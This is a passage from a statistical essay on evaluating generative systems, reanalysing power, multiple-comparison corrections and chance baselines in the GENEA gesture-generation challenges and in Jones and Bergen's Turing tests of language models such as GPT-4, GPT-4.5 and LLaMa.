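| Test, at 80% power | Votes per system | Votes for ten systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% against chance, uncorrected | 785 | 7,850 |
| 55% against chance, Bonferroni over 10 | 1,330 | 13,300 |
| Two systems 5 points apart, uncorrected | 1,570 | 15,700 |
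| Two systems 5 points apart, Bonferroni over 45 | 3,370 | 33,700 |

When both tests are corrected for multiple comparisons, the between-system test needs about 2.5 times as many votes as the test against chance. The ratio between the first and last rows is more than four, partly because only the last row includes the correction. Raters answered "equal" in 23% of the full-body votes, and an analysis that handles ties properly would need roughly 23% fewer votes in every row.

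The full-body study had about 887 votes per condition. The organizers had aimed for 880 to match the number of ratings in their human-likeness study, not because of a power calculation. By the formula, this gave them about an 85% chance of detecting a system at 55% with an uncorrected test against chance. For two systems 5 points apart, the chance of detecting the difference was about 56% with an uncorrected between-system test and about 12% with a Bonferroni correction. To have an 80% chance after correction, two systems had to be nearly 10 points apart, but the best and worst synthetic conditions were only 9 points apart. The study was well suited to comparing synthetic gestures with natural ones but unlikely to rank the synthetic systems, so the 32 unresolved pairs provide very little evidence about whether those systems are equally good.

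### What the cheaper test leaves out, and what self-comparison gains

Tests against chance cannot fill that gap. If the old and new versions of a system both beat chance, the developer still doesn't know whether the new one is better. Beating chance also doesn't mean that a system is good. With about 20,000 votes, a system with a true score of 51% would usually pass. FSB scored 3.8 points above chance, about a sixth of the margin for natural motion. FBT did not beat chance, but its interval reaches 55.0%, so the study did not show that its gestures are unrelated to the speech.

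One advantage the self-comparison design still has is that it mostly removed the bias that spoiled the 2020 ratings. FSH had the best synthetic appropriateness score but a median human-likeness rating of only 36 out of 100. FSA had a human-likeness rating of 71, slightly but significantly above the 70 for natural motion capture, yet scored 17 points below natural motion on appropriateness. With the 2020 sliders, FSA would probably have beaten FSH easily. Kucherenko and colleagues describe the change as accepting lower resolution in exchange for lower bias. That was a good trade, because collecting more votes can make up for low resolution but would not have removed the 2020 bias.

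The design may also allow comparisons across studies. A slider rating depends on which other videos are on the page, so a new system's rating is hard to compare with those of older systems unless raters see the older systems again. A self-comparison score involves no other system, so the organizers think later researchers using the same data could compare their results with the published scores without collecting new votes on the old systems. Natural motion gives some support for this, since it had similar scores in the full-body study (74.0%) and the upper-body study (75.4%).

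The synthetic systems were less consistent. The team behind FSH also entered the upper-body tier, where its system scored 55.1%, sixth of the ten synthetic conditions. This was not a repeat of the same test, because teams could submit different motion to each tier and raters saw different parts of the body. But all four significant differences between synthetic conditions depend on FSH's 60.5%, so it would be good to replicate that score before relying on it.

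To make such comparisons easier, the organizers recommend that future studies report effect sizes with exact 95% intervals. Comparing a new score with a published one is a between-system comparison, with sampling error in both scores. If the published system has only 887 votes, a new study cannot have an 80% chance of detecting a difference much smaller than 5 points, however many votes it collects for its own system.

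## The 2023 gesture-generation challenge, where five of fourteen systems differed from chance

The GENEA organizers did not correct their tests against chance for multiple comparisons in 2022 or 2023, and they explained why only in 2023. They argued that five of the fourteen artificial systems had differed from chance in a new and difficult study, which they considered far too many to be luck. This claim about the systems as a group holds up fairly well. Most of the claims about individual systems are weaker, and the published vote counts show how much weaker.

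### Fifteen conditions and a five-point answer

Twelve teams entered systems that animated one person in a two-person conversation. For the first time, the organizers also supplied the partner's speech and movements. Kucherenko and colleagues evaluated 15 conditions: natural motion capture (NA), the teams' systems (SA to SL) and two baselines adapted from a 2022 entry. The baseline BM uses only the animated character's own speech, while BD also uses information about the partner.

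In the human-likeness study, 200 people watched silent videos and rated the motion with sliders. Natural motion had a median rating of 71 out of 100, SG had 69, and SF had 65. The other systems' medians ranged from 9 to 51. In the speech study, 600 people compared matched and mismatched motion, as in 2022, to judge whether the motion suited the character's own speech. In the partner study, 423 people judged whether the motion suited the conversation partner.

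Unlike the 2022 raters, the 2023 raters could also say whether the video they chose was clearly or only slightly better. The organizers scored a vote as 2 if the matched video was clearly better, 1 if it was slightly better, 0 if the two were equal, −1 if the mismatched video was slightly better, and −2 if it was clearly better. The mean appropriateness score is the average of these votes. A system that ignores the input being tested should score 0 in the long run.

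In the partner study, for example, SA received 77 votes of 2, 243 of 1, 444 of 0, 194 of −1 and 55 of −2. Its score is

(2 × 77 + 243 − 194 − 2 × 55) / 1,013 = 93 / 1,013 = 0.092

The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n votes and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With about a thousand votes, t is 1.96, the same as for a normal distribution. SA's votes have a standard deviation of 0.97, so the interval is 0.092 ± 0.060, or 0.03 to 0.15. This interval excludes 0, so SA differs significantly from chance.

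Unlike the 2022 analysis, this method does not overstate the variance when there are many ties. But it assumes that a clear preference is worth exactly twice as much as a slight one.

### Changing only the partner

To test whether systems respond to the partner, the organizers had to change only the partner's behavior. They picked 29 recorded segments in which the partner was talking and the main character visibly reacted, for instance by nodding. For each segment they made a second, artificial version that kept the main character's speech but replaced the partner's speech and motion with those of a partner from a different conversation. The teams' systems generated motion for both versions.

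Raters saw the two motions in side-by-side videos. Both videos showed the original partner and played the original sound, so only the main character's motion differed. Raters chose the video in which that motion better suited the interaction.

Two of the fourteen systems, BM and SF, serve as a check on this design because they ignore the partner. *The DiffuseStyleGesture+ entry to the GENEA Challenge 2023* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that SF uses no information about the partner and that its developers expected it to score at chance. BM scored −0.01 and SF 0.04, and neither score differs significantly from 0.

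Natural motion (NA) scored 0.63, but this isn't a fair target for the systems. The organizers couldn't record how a person would have reacted in a conversation that never took place, so they took NA's mismatched motion from another conversation. That motion fitted neither the new partner nor the character's own speech. The organizers call NA's score an upper bound that systems probably can't reach.

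Among the artificial systems, SA (0.09), BD (0.07) and SL (0.07) scored significantly above chance. SG (−0.09) and SH (−0.21) scored significantly below it. The other nine did not differ significantly from chance.

### Three analyses in one paper

The organizers used one correction for multiple comparisons when testing human-likeness and another when testing differences in appropriateness. They did not correct the tests against chance.

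| Study | Comparison | Test | Correction | Significant results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | between systems | Mann-Whitney | Holm | 93 of 105 pairs |
| Speech | against chance | t-interval | none | 12 of 14 systems |
| Speech | between systems | Welch's t-test | Benjamini-Hochberg | 56 of 105 pairs |
| Partner | against chance | t-interval | none | 5 of 14 systems |
| Partner | between systems | Welch's t-test | Benjamini-Hochberg | 45 of 105 pairs |

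The pairs include natural motion, which also beat chance in both appropriateness studies.

All the between-system tests are unpaired. For human-likeness, the organizers gave up paired tests because each page had only eight sliders for 15 conditions, so two systems seldom appeared together. The 200 raters saw 2,000 pages. The number of ratings per condition suggests that natural motion was on every page and each other condition on about half of them. If so, any two artificial systems shared only about 23% of the pages, and a paired test would have discarded more than half of each system's ratings.

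One sentence in the paper makes this unclear. It says that the analysis kept only pages on which both conditions had valid ratings, which would lose the advantage. *GENEA Challenge 2023 Human-Likeness subjective evaluation data* (2023) contains the individual responses and the analysis code, so readers can check what the organizers did.

In the appropriateness studies, each page showed only one condition, so there were no direct pairs. An analyst could still have paired results by speech segment or by rater. The organizers found no noteworthy difference between paired and unpaired t-tests on data from an earlier study, and did not design the challenge around pairing.

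The choice of correction mattered more. Recalculating Welch's tests for the partner study from the published counts and correcting them with Holm's method gives about 26 significant pairs. Fourteen involve natural motion and 11 involve SH, leaving only the pair SA and SG. The same recalculation with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives 42 pairs, slightly fewer than the published 45. The numbers of significant pairs in the 2022 and 2023 challenges are therefore not directly comparable, because the 2022 challenge used Holm's method and the 2023 challenge used Benjamini-Hochberg.

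All 12 systems that beat chance in the speech study would still have done so after Holm's correction. The largest of their p-values, recalculated as 0.007 for SH, is below Holm's threshold of 0.017 for that test.

In the speech study, Yang and colleagues report that SF and SG did not differ significantly with 448 raters, but that SG was significantly better with 600. They take this to mean that the difference is small and needs many raters to detect. The final result doesn't fit that explanation well, because SG finished 0.19 points ahead with a p-value below 0.0001, and 448 raters should have been enough to detect a gap of that size. The gap among those first 448 must have been much smaller. Adding raters because an interim result is close to significance raises the false positive rate, though that is unlikely to explain a p-value this low.

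### How unlikely is five of fourteen?

The organizers' argument is that five significant results in 14 tests would be very unlikely by luck, even without a correction. They do not give a probability, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose that no system responds to the partner in a way raters can detect, so that all 14 null hypotheses are true, and that the tests are independent. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the average number of false positives is 14 × 0.05 = 0.7. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count:

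| False positives in 14 tests | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.0037 |
| 5 or more | 0.0004 |

Under these assumptions, if every system were at chance, five or more would test as different from chance in about one in 2,300 such studies, so the organizers are right to reject that possibility.

The challenge paper also concludes that a notable fraction of the systems produce different motion depending on the partner. Rejecting the hypothesis that no system differs from chance only establishes that at least one does, but the same arithmetic supports a stronger claim. If only two systems truly differed from chance, the other 12 must have produced at least three false positives, which has a probability of about 0.02. If three truly differed, the other 11 must have produced at least two, which has a probability of about 0.10 and is plausible.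 So the count supports the claim that at least three of the 14 systems differ from chance, though whether that is a notable fraction is a matter of judgment.

Of the five systems that differed from chance, three (SA, BD and SL) scored above it and two scored below. Only the three above chance are evidence that a system responds well to the partner. If all 14 systems were at chance, each test would have a 2.5% probability of a false positive above chance, and the probability of three or more would be about 0.5%.

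### Which five?

None of this identifies the systems. The p-values below are the six smallest of the 14. They are recalculated from the published vote counts and do not appear in the paper.

| System | Mean score (95% interval) | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SH | −0.21 ± 0.07 | below 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| SA | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.0027 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 |
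| SL | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.0042, stop | 0.0107 |
| BD | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.020 | not reached | 0.0143 |
| SG | −0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.024 | not reached | 0.0179 |
| SB | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.070 | not reached | 0.0214 |

With Holm's correction, only SH and SA still differ significantly from chance, SH easily and SA narrowly. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives the same result, because SL's p-value and all larger ones exceed their thresholds. Correction therefore reduces the number of systems above chance from three to one and the number below chance from two to one.

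The data support the claim that at least three systems differ from chance, although only two can be identified. With 14 tests, a single false positive could easily have a p-value like that of SL, BD or SG, but it would be surprising if all three were false positives. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that at least one of the three differs from chance without knowing which.

SL is a borderline case whose significance depends on small choices in the analysis. Including natural motion in the family raises the number of tests to 15 and moves SL to rank four, where the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.0133, so SL's p-value of 0.0131 just passes. A sign test, which ignores how strong each preference was, gives SL a p-value of about 0.005. That passes the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold even with 14 tests but still misses Holm's. Neither change makes BD or SG significant.

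All five systems would remain significant at an FDR of 7% instead of 5%, because the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at rank five would be 0.025 and SG's p-value is 0.024. A 7% rate is reasonable for a developer who wants a shortlist of systems to study further. The uncorrected result for SL or BD is weak support for a team's public claim that its own system responds to the conversation partner.

### Shared clips and shared raters

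These calculations wrongly treat every vote as independent. Each system's votes, about a thousand in all, concern only 29 pairs of videos, or about 35 votes per pair. If one clip in a pair looks better for reasons unrelated to the partner, most of those 35 raters will prefer it.

In the 2022 design, attractive clips helped the matched and mismatched sides equally. The partner study lacks this balance for the artificial systems, because motion generated for the artificial conversation appeared only on the mismatched side. If one of those clips happened to be attractive, it helped only that side. This can affect even a system that ignores the partner if it generates motion with some randomness, because its two clips for a segment will then differ.

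A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If m votes concern each pair of videos, and a share ρ of the variance in votes comes from which pair the rater saw, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 35 and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.68 and the standard errors grow by 30%. Even without a correction, only SH and SA would then be significant. The probability of two or more false positives in 14 tests is 15%, so the counting argument would no longer hold. Even with ρ = 0.01, SA would have a p-value of about 0.009 and would no longer be significant under Holm's method. SH would remain significant until ρ reached roughly 0.09.

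Nobody can estimate ρ from the published totals, and the challenge's project page links to individual responses for the human-likeness study but not for the appropriateness studies. A simple remedy is to average the votes for each clip and treat the clips as the observations. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) does this with 15 motion sequences. The adjustment matters for claims about conversations in general. If the claim is only that raters prefer SA's matched motion on these 29 segments, differences between segments are not sampling error.

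The 14 tests also depend on one another, because the same raters judged all the systems on the same segments. Each rater cast about 36 votes, two or three for each condition. Dependence doesn't change the average number of false positives, 0.7, but it can cluster them, making five at once more likely than in the binomial table. If we assume nothing about the dependence, the average of 0.7 implies only that the probability of five or more false positives is at most 0.7/5, or 14%.

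The five significant results fall on both sides of chance, which a shift common to all the scores does not explain well. Such dependence could arise if several of the artificial partners happened to prompt odd-looking motion from every system, raising all the scores together.

SH alone provides the best evidence against the hypothesis that every system was at chance. Its p-value is about 4 in a billion, and it stays below one in a million after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests. Bonferroni's method allows any dependence between the tests, but it does not correct a p-value that is too small because of shared clips. The claim that at least one system differs from chance is therefore safe, while the claim that at least three differ requires both votes and tests that are close to independent.

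### What a score below chance means

A system that ignores the partner cannot reliably score below 0, just as someone guessing on a true-or-false exam cannot reliably get most answers wrong. If SH's score is not due to chance, its motion depends on the partner, and raters preferred the motion it made for a different partner.

This makes the ranking hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues point out that SF, which ignores the partner, scored significantly higher than both SG and SH. That is correct as a comparison of scores, and anyone choosing a system for these conversations might prefer SF. But SF lacks the ability the study was meant to measure, while SH apparently has some of it, but with an effect in the wrong direction. A one-sided test for scores above chance would have classed SH as no better than chance and missed the largest effect of any artificial system in the study.

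It is unclear why raters preferred the wrong motion. The organizers suggest that it may have to do with the character listening instead of speaking, the artificial conversations, or the presence of two characters on screen. In the artificial conversations, a system receives speech from two people who were never talking to each other. If that caused the preference, SH's score would be weaker evidence of how it responds to real partners. For example, if the artificial input made SH's character calmer and raters liked calm listeners, the score would fall below 0 even if SH responded appropriately to real partners.

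SG's score below 0 is puzzling because it had the best scores of any artificial system for human-likeness and for matching the character's own speech. Its developers, Deichler, Mehta and colleagues, offer two explanations in *Diffusion-Based Co-Speech Gesture Generation Using Joint Text and Audio Representation* (2023). One is that they gave the system the partner's speech but ran out of time to include the partner's motion, so it could not mirror movements. That could explain a score near 0, but not one below it.

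Their other explanation is cross-talk. Each person's microphone had picked up some of the other's voice, and the team silenced these parts so that the character would not gesture while listening. They speculate that systems trained on the uncleaned audio reacted to the leaked voice and so did better in the matching test. This seems unlikely to explain much, because the artificial conversations reused the main character's audio unchanged. Any leaked voice would therefore have given a system the same cue for both videos.

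SG's result may also be a false positive. Its p-value is 0.024 before correction, and its score does not differ significantly from chance after either correction method. It is worth looking for explanations of SH's result, but a second study should confirm SG's result before anyone tries to explain it.

### Significant and still small

SL scored 0.07 on a scale from −2 to 2, which is significant without correction for multiple comparisons. If every rater had found the matched video slightly better, the score would have been 1. Raters preferred the matched video in 319 of SL's 1,009 votes, preferred the mismatched one in 251, and saw no difference in 439. Splitting the ties evenly gives the matched video 53.4% of the votes, an advantage that someone watching a few clips would be very unlikely to notice.

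The result is significant because there were many votes. SL's standard error is 0.029, so its score is 2.5 standard errors from 0. With 100 votes, the standard error would have been about 0.09, and the same score would have been less than one standard error from 0.

The p-value also depends on how much the votes vary. SB has the same score as SL to two decimals and almost the same number of votes, but its p-value is 0.070. Raters saw a difference between SB's two videos more often than between SL's and had stronger preferences in both directions, so SB's standard error is larger, at 0.040. As with FSB and FSC in 2022, only one of the two systems, SL, beats chance, but this is no reason to think that SL is better than SB.

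The comparison between the two baselines seems cleaner, since BD is a version of BM with information about the partner added. The organizers note that BD differed from chance, as they had hoped, and that BM did not. A direct test of the difference between them, 0.08, gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.053. Testing BD against chance is well justified here, because BM ignores the partner and its long-run score is known to be 0. Using BM's measured score instead only adds sampling error. But BD's p-value of 0.020 is one of 14, and it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

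Losing significance after Bonferroni correction is weak evidence against an effect this small. If a system's true score were 0.07 and its votes varied as much as SL's, a study of this size would find a significant difference from chance about two-thirds of the time without the correction, but only about 30% of the time with it. So BD and SL may well respond to the partner a little.

The organizers describe the best systems as barely above chance in the partner study. *Reality Check* (2026), a paper on how a character's appearance affects ratings, reports that many gesture systems still match speech only slightly better than chance, but that a large model of two-person conversations published in 2025 aligned its gestures about as well as motion capture. It concludes that the field may need more sensitive evaluations to detect further improvements.

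## Turing tests, and what "no better than chance" shows

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the person cannot reliably tell which is which. The machine therefore does well if raters cannot beat chance, whereas the organizers of the gesture challenges were looking for scores that differed from chance. A result that does not differ significantly from 50% is only weak evidence that raters are guessing, because failing to reject a null hypothesis is weak evidence that it is true. In one common version of the test, 50% may also be the wrong value to test against.

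Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests that raise both problems. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and some later writers took a 30% success rate for the machine as the pass mark. Jones and Bergen call that figure arbitrary and use 50% instead, because at that rate raters would be doing no better than guessing.

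### One witness at a time

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. About a hundred of them served as human witnesses. Each of the others talked to one witness, human or AI, for up to five minutes and then judged which it was. This is called a two-party test because the rater never sees a human and a machine side by side. Each rater gave only one verdict, so the verdicts are independent.

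The three machines were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI language models prompted to act like a casual young person who makes spelling mistakes, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The prompt was adapted from the best of many that Jones and Bergen had tried in an exploratory study, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* The best of many variants usually owes some of its lead to luck, so it was important to test the prompt again on new data. GPT-4's score did not fall in the new games, where raters judged it human 54% of the time, compared with 49.7% in the exploratory games.

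The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and numbers of games.

| Witness | Judged human | Share | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 68 of 101 | 67% | 57.7% to 75.7% |
| GPT-4 | 54 of 100 | 54% | 44.3% to 63.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 of 101 | 50% | 40.9% to 60.0% |
| ELIZA | 22 of 100 | 22% | 15.0% to 31.1% |

GPT-4's score does not differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.42), and ELIZA's is far below it. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 passes this version of the test.

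### How readiness to say "human" moves the score

If raters could not tell GPT-4 from a person at all, they would call both human equally often, but not necessarily 50% of the time. Trusting raters might call 80% of all witnesses human, and suspicious raters might call 30% human. In this study, raters called real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 would have to match that rate.

Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell two things apart from the rater's general readiness to give one of the answers. It assumes that every conversation leaves the rater with some impression of how human the witness seemed. These impressions vary, and they form one bell curve for people and another for the machine. The rater says "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width, and the distance between their centers, measured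 in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(share of people judged human) − z(share of machines judged human)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For GPT-4, d' = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. A d' of 0 would mean raters could not tell GPT-4 from people.

The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It equals minus the average of the two z-values, here −0.27. A negative value means that raters leaned toward saying "human". *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same formula for d' but counts "AI" as the positive answer, which gives the same value of d'.

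If sensitivity stays at 0.34 and only the threshold moves, GPT-4's score changes a great deal:

| Raters | Real people judged human | GPT-4 judged human | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious | 40% | 28% | 56% |
| Neutral | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| As in the study | 67% | 54% | 56.5% |
| Trusting | 80% | 69% | 55% |

GPT-4 would clearly have failed a test against 50% with suspicious raters and scored significantly above 50% with trusting ones, even though the raters in every row are equally good at telling GPT-4 from a person.

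Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of people whom raters correctly call human and the share of machines they correctly call AI. In the study it was (67% + 46%)/2 = 56.5%. Guessing gives 50% however often the rater says "human", so 50% is a proper chance baseline. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), which ran Turing-like tests on language and vision tasks, uses this average as its main score.

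How often raters say "human" probably depends on what they expect. About three-quarters of the raters in the 2024 study were talking to a machine, but they were told only that their partner would be a human or an AI. If they had known the proportions, they would presumably have said "AI" more often, and every witness would have scored lower. Jones and Bergen suggest that as people's confidence in AI grows, they will misidentify more humans as AI. That shift would lower GPT-4's score too, even if GPT-4 and people's ability to spot it stayed the same.

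### Was GPT-4 worse than real people?

Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4 with the human witnesses and report that the humans scored significantly higher (z = 2.42, p = 0.017). This would mean that GPT-4 passed when compared with 50% but failed when compared with the human witnesses.

That p-value appears to belong to a different comparison. Recalculating the test from the counts gives z = 1.93 and p = 0.054 for people against GPT-4. For people against GPT-3.5, it gives z = 2.417, exactly the published value. The same thing happens with the published test of GPT-4 against ELIZA: its z of 4.11 is what the counts give for GPT-3.5 against ELIZA. The likely explanation is that both numbers came from a regression in which GPT-3.5 was the reference group. (GPT-4 does beat ELIZA easily, with a recalculated z of 4.54.)

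People scored 13 points higher than GPT-4, with a 95% interval for the difference from about 0 to 27 points. The study was too small to settle whether raters were unable to tell GPT-4 from people or could do so considerably better than chance. Testing GPT-4's score against 50% hides this uncertainty, because 54% looks like a clear pass.

Later studies also need a comparison with real people's scores. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, added a study of undergraduates in which the newer model GPT-4o scored 77% and real people 71%. GPT-4o was therefore 27 points above 50% but only 6 points above real people. The published abstract also states the original finding more cautiously, saying that GPT-4 passes "on some interpretations".

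In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people read transcripts of such conversations and judge one witness at a time. The readers judged real people to be human 73% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rate was 84% when it was prompted to use an informal style, significantly higher than for real people, and 64% when it was prompted to use a sarcastic one. The two baselines can therefore lead to different conclusions. The sarcastic version's 64% is well above 50% but below the 73% for real people, and the comparison with real people gives a d' of about 0.25.

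### Choosing between a person and a machine

In a three-party test, the rater talks to a human and a machine at the same time and then decides which one is human. Other researchers had already used this design with older models when Jones and Bergen reported their first results from it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) adds a third study and presents the final analysis.

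Here 50% is the right null hypothesis. Exactly one witness is human and the rater has to pick one, so a general readiness to say "human" cannot help the machine. A rater could still favor the witness on the left, for example, but that pulls the score toward 50% as long as the machine is equally likely to be on either side. Comparing two witnesses is also easier than judging one at a time. If signal detection theory's assumptions hold, a rater with a d' of 0.34 picks the human in about 59% of direct comparisons but has a balanced accuracy of 56.5% when judging single witnesses.

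The first two studies tested 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant was the rater in four five-minute rounds and a witness in four others. Each rater met one machine from each of four groups, so nobody judged the same machine twice. This avoids most of the dependence between votes that affected the gesture studies, although the same person could appear as the human witness in several games.

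The study tested GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) and LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) with two prompts each. The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The no-persona prompt only told it to convince the rater that it was human and gave some background information. GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA served as baselines. As in 2024, the researchers chose the persona prompt and the two main models in an exploratory study, then tested them on new data. This time the exploratory study covered five prompts and seven models.

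The published counts cover 1,023 games. A machine wins when the rater picks it as the human. The intervals are recalculated from the counts.

| Machine | Undergraduates: wins (95% interval) | Prolific workers: wins (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107, 69% (60 to 77) | 111 of 147, 76% (68 to 82) |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108, 45% (36 to 55) | 90 of 139, 65% (57 to 72) |
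| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53, 26% (16 to 40) | 33 of 70, 47% (36 to 59) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65, 28% (18 to 40) | 32 of 76, 42% (32 to 53) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60, 18% (11 to 30) | 20 of 73, 27% (18 to 39) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54, 17% (9 to 29) | 18 of 71, 25% (17 to 37) |

Across both populations, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. Jones and Bergen conclude that both pass. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is much stronger, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both populations, while LLaMa's win rate among the undergraduates was not significantly different from 50%.

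### What a 56% average hides

LLaMa's 56% win rate is an average over games with Prolific workers, where it won 65%, and games with undergraduates, where it won 45%. The difference is 19 points (95% interval 7 to 32, p ≈ 0.002). The average depends on how many games each population played, so with more undergraduates in the study it would have been closer to 50%.

The difference is unlikely to result from picking out the most striking of six machines, because it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six, and every machine did worse with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common, for instance by asking about lunch spots on campus. The prompts and the human witnesses also differed between the two populations, so the raters' skill may not fully explain the difference.

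The claim that raters cannot tell LLaMa from a person applies only to the raters tested. The Prolific workers picked LLaMa significantly more often than the real person. The undergraduates picked it slightly less often than the real person, and with 108 games the interval for their accuracy at finding the human runs from 45% to 64%.

### Equivalence tests

To show that a difference is small, the analyst has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose the margin is 10 points, so a win rate between 40% and 60% counts as close enough to 50%. In an equivalence test, unlike in the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the true win rate is outside this range, and the analyst needs evidence to reject it.

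The most common method for showing equivalence uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the null hypothesis that the true win rate is 40% or lower, and the other tests the null hypothesis that it is 60% or higher. The analyst declares equivalence only after rejecting both, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, describes. Each test uses the full 0.05 level because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true. This gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

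For LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games with undergraduates, the two tests come out differently:

| Null hypothesis | z | One-sided p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True win rate is 60% or higher | −3.10 | 0.001 | reject |
| True win rate is 40% or lower | 1.14 | 0.13 | keep |

The data do not establish equivalence, because the 90% interval runs from 37.7% to 53.3% and so extends below 40%. They would establish it only if the margin were at least 12.3 points. The test against 40% is the one that fails, and it is the one that matters for a Turing test, since a win rate of 40% would mean that raters identify the human 60% of the time. Someone who cares only whether raters can identify the machine could drop the test against 60% and run a non-inferiority test, but LLaMa would fail that too.

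The study had too few games to establish whether the undergraduates could spot LLaMa, so this result is not evidence that they could. If LLaMa's true win rate had been exactly 50%, a study with 108 games would have shown equivalence within 10 points only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of showing it would take about 214 games, or about 860 with a 5-point margin.

The usual criterion for passing is a win rate not significantly below 50%. This creates a perverse incentive to run small studies, which make it easier to pass. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won only 42% of its games with Prolific workers, but with just 76 games the difference from 50% was not significant, so the paper describes this win rate as indistinguishable from that of humans. An equivalence test removes the incentive because a system cannot pass it with too little data.

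*BEAGLE* (2026) reports a Turing-style test of BEAGLE, a system that imitates records of students' work. In the test, 71 people made 852 judgments. They called 62.2% of the real students' records real, and 56.6% of BEAGLE's. The paper reports a d' of 0.15 and tests it against a margin of 0.3 in either direction. Both one-sided tests are significant (the larger p-value is 0.038), which supports equivalence within that margin.

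How convincing this is depends on the margin. A d' of 0.3 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The paper calls an effect of that size negligible, but some readers may disagree, since GPT-4's d' in the 2024 test was only slightly larger, at 0.34. The standard error also assumes that all 852 judgments are independent, although each person made about twelve of them, and even a small correction could raise the p-value of 0.038 above 0.05. Still, reporting the margin lets readers dispute it, which they can't do if a paper says only that accuracy did not differ from chance.

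### ELIZA as a check on the experiment

Jones and Bergen recognize that their criterion involves confirming a null hypothesis. To address this, they point to ELIZA, which they included as a manipulation check, a condition with a predictable result if the experiment is working. If raters had been choosing at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won 18% with undergraduates and 27% with Prolific workers, both significantly below 50%. They infer that the design can detect a difference between humans and machines, so the absence of one for LLaMa is informative.

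The check does rule out a broken experiment. It would be hard to take a Turing test seriously if its raters could not spot a chatbot from the 1960s. But ELIZA lost by a wide margin, so it shows only that the study could detect large differences. The relevant question for LLaMa is whether 108 games would have revealed a small one:

| If raters truly find the human in | Chance of a significant result, 108 games | With the authors' halved p-values |
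| --- | --- | --- |
| 82% of games (as with ELIZA) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 67% | 79% |
| 55% | 27% | 40% |

These figures are for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The study would probably have detected a machine that raters identify 60% of the time, but probably have missed one that they identify 55% of the time.

ELIZA's score is also consistent with a good deal of guessing. If every attentive rater had identified ELIZA as the machine and the rest had guessed at random, its 27% win rate with Prolific workers would mean that about 55% of the verdicts were guesses. This is an upper limit, and the true share is probably much lower, because many raters who chose ELIZA as the human gave a reason, such as that an AI would not be so rude. But any guessing also pulls the other machines' win rates toward 50%, which makes it easier for them to pass.

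A harder check would use a machine that attentive raters can identify only some of the time. The models without a persona come close to this. Together they won 27% of their games with undergraduates and 45% with Prolific workers (p ≈ 0.003). So the Prolific workers, who passed the ELIZA check, had trouble identifying machines that the undergraduates identified fairly easily. The different human witnesses may explain some of this gap, but it is still a reason to be careful with null results from Prolific.

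### Which tests were corrected

The final paper reports at least 24 tests on individual machines for the two five-minute studies, not counting the comparisons between prompts or the exploratory analyses of factors such as raters' age and experience.

| Question | Machines | Tests over two populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the win rate below 50%? | both persona models, both no-persona models of the same kind, ELIZA | 10 |
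| Is the win rate above 50%? | both persona models | 4 |
| Is the win rate higher than ELIZA's? | all five language-model conditions | 10 |

Jones and Bergen state in the preprint that they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for two of their hypotheses. They halved the p-values for two others, including the central hypothesis that raters would do no better than chance. A Bonferroni correction for two tests would instead double the p-values.

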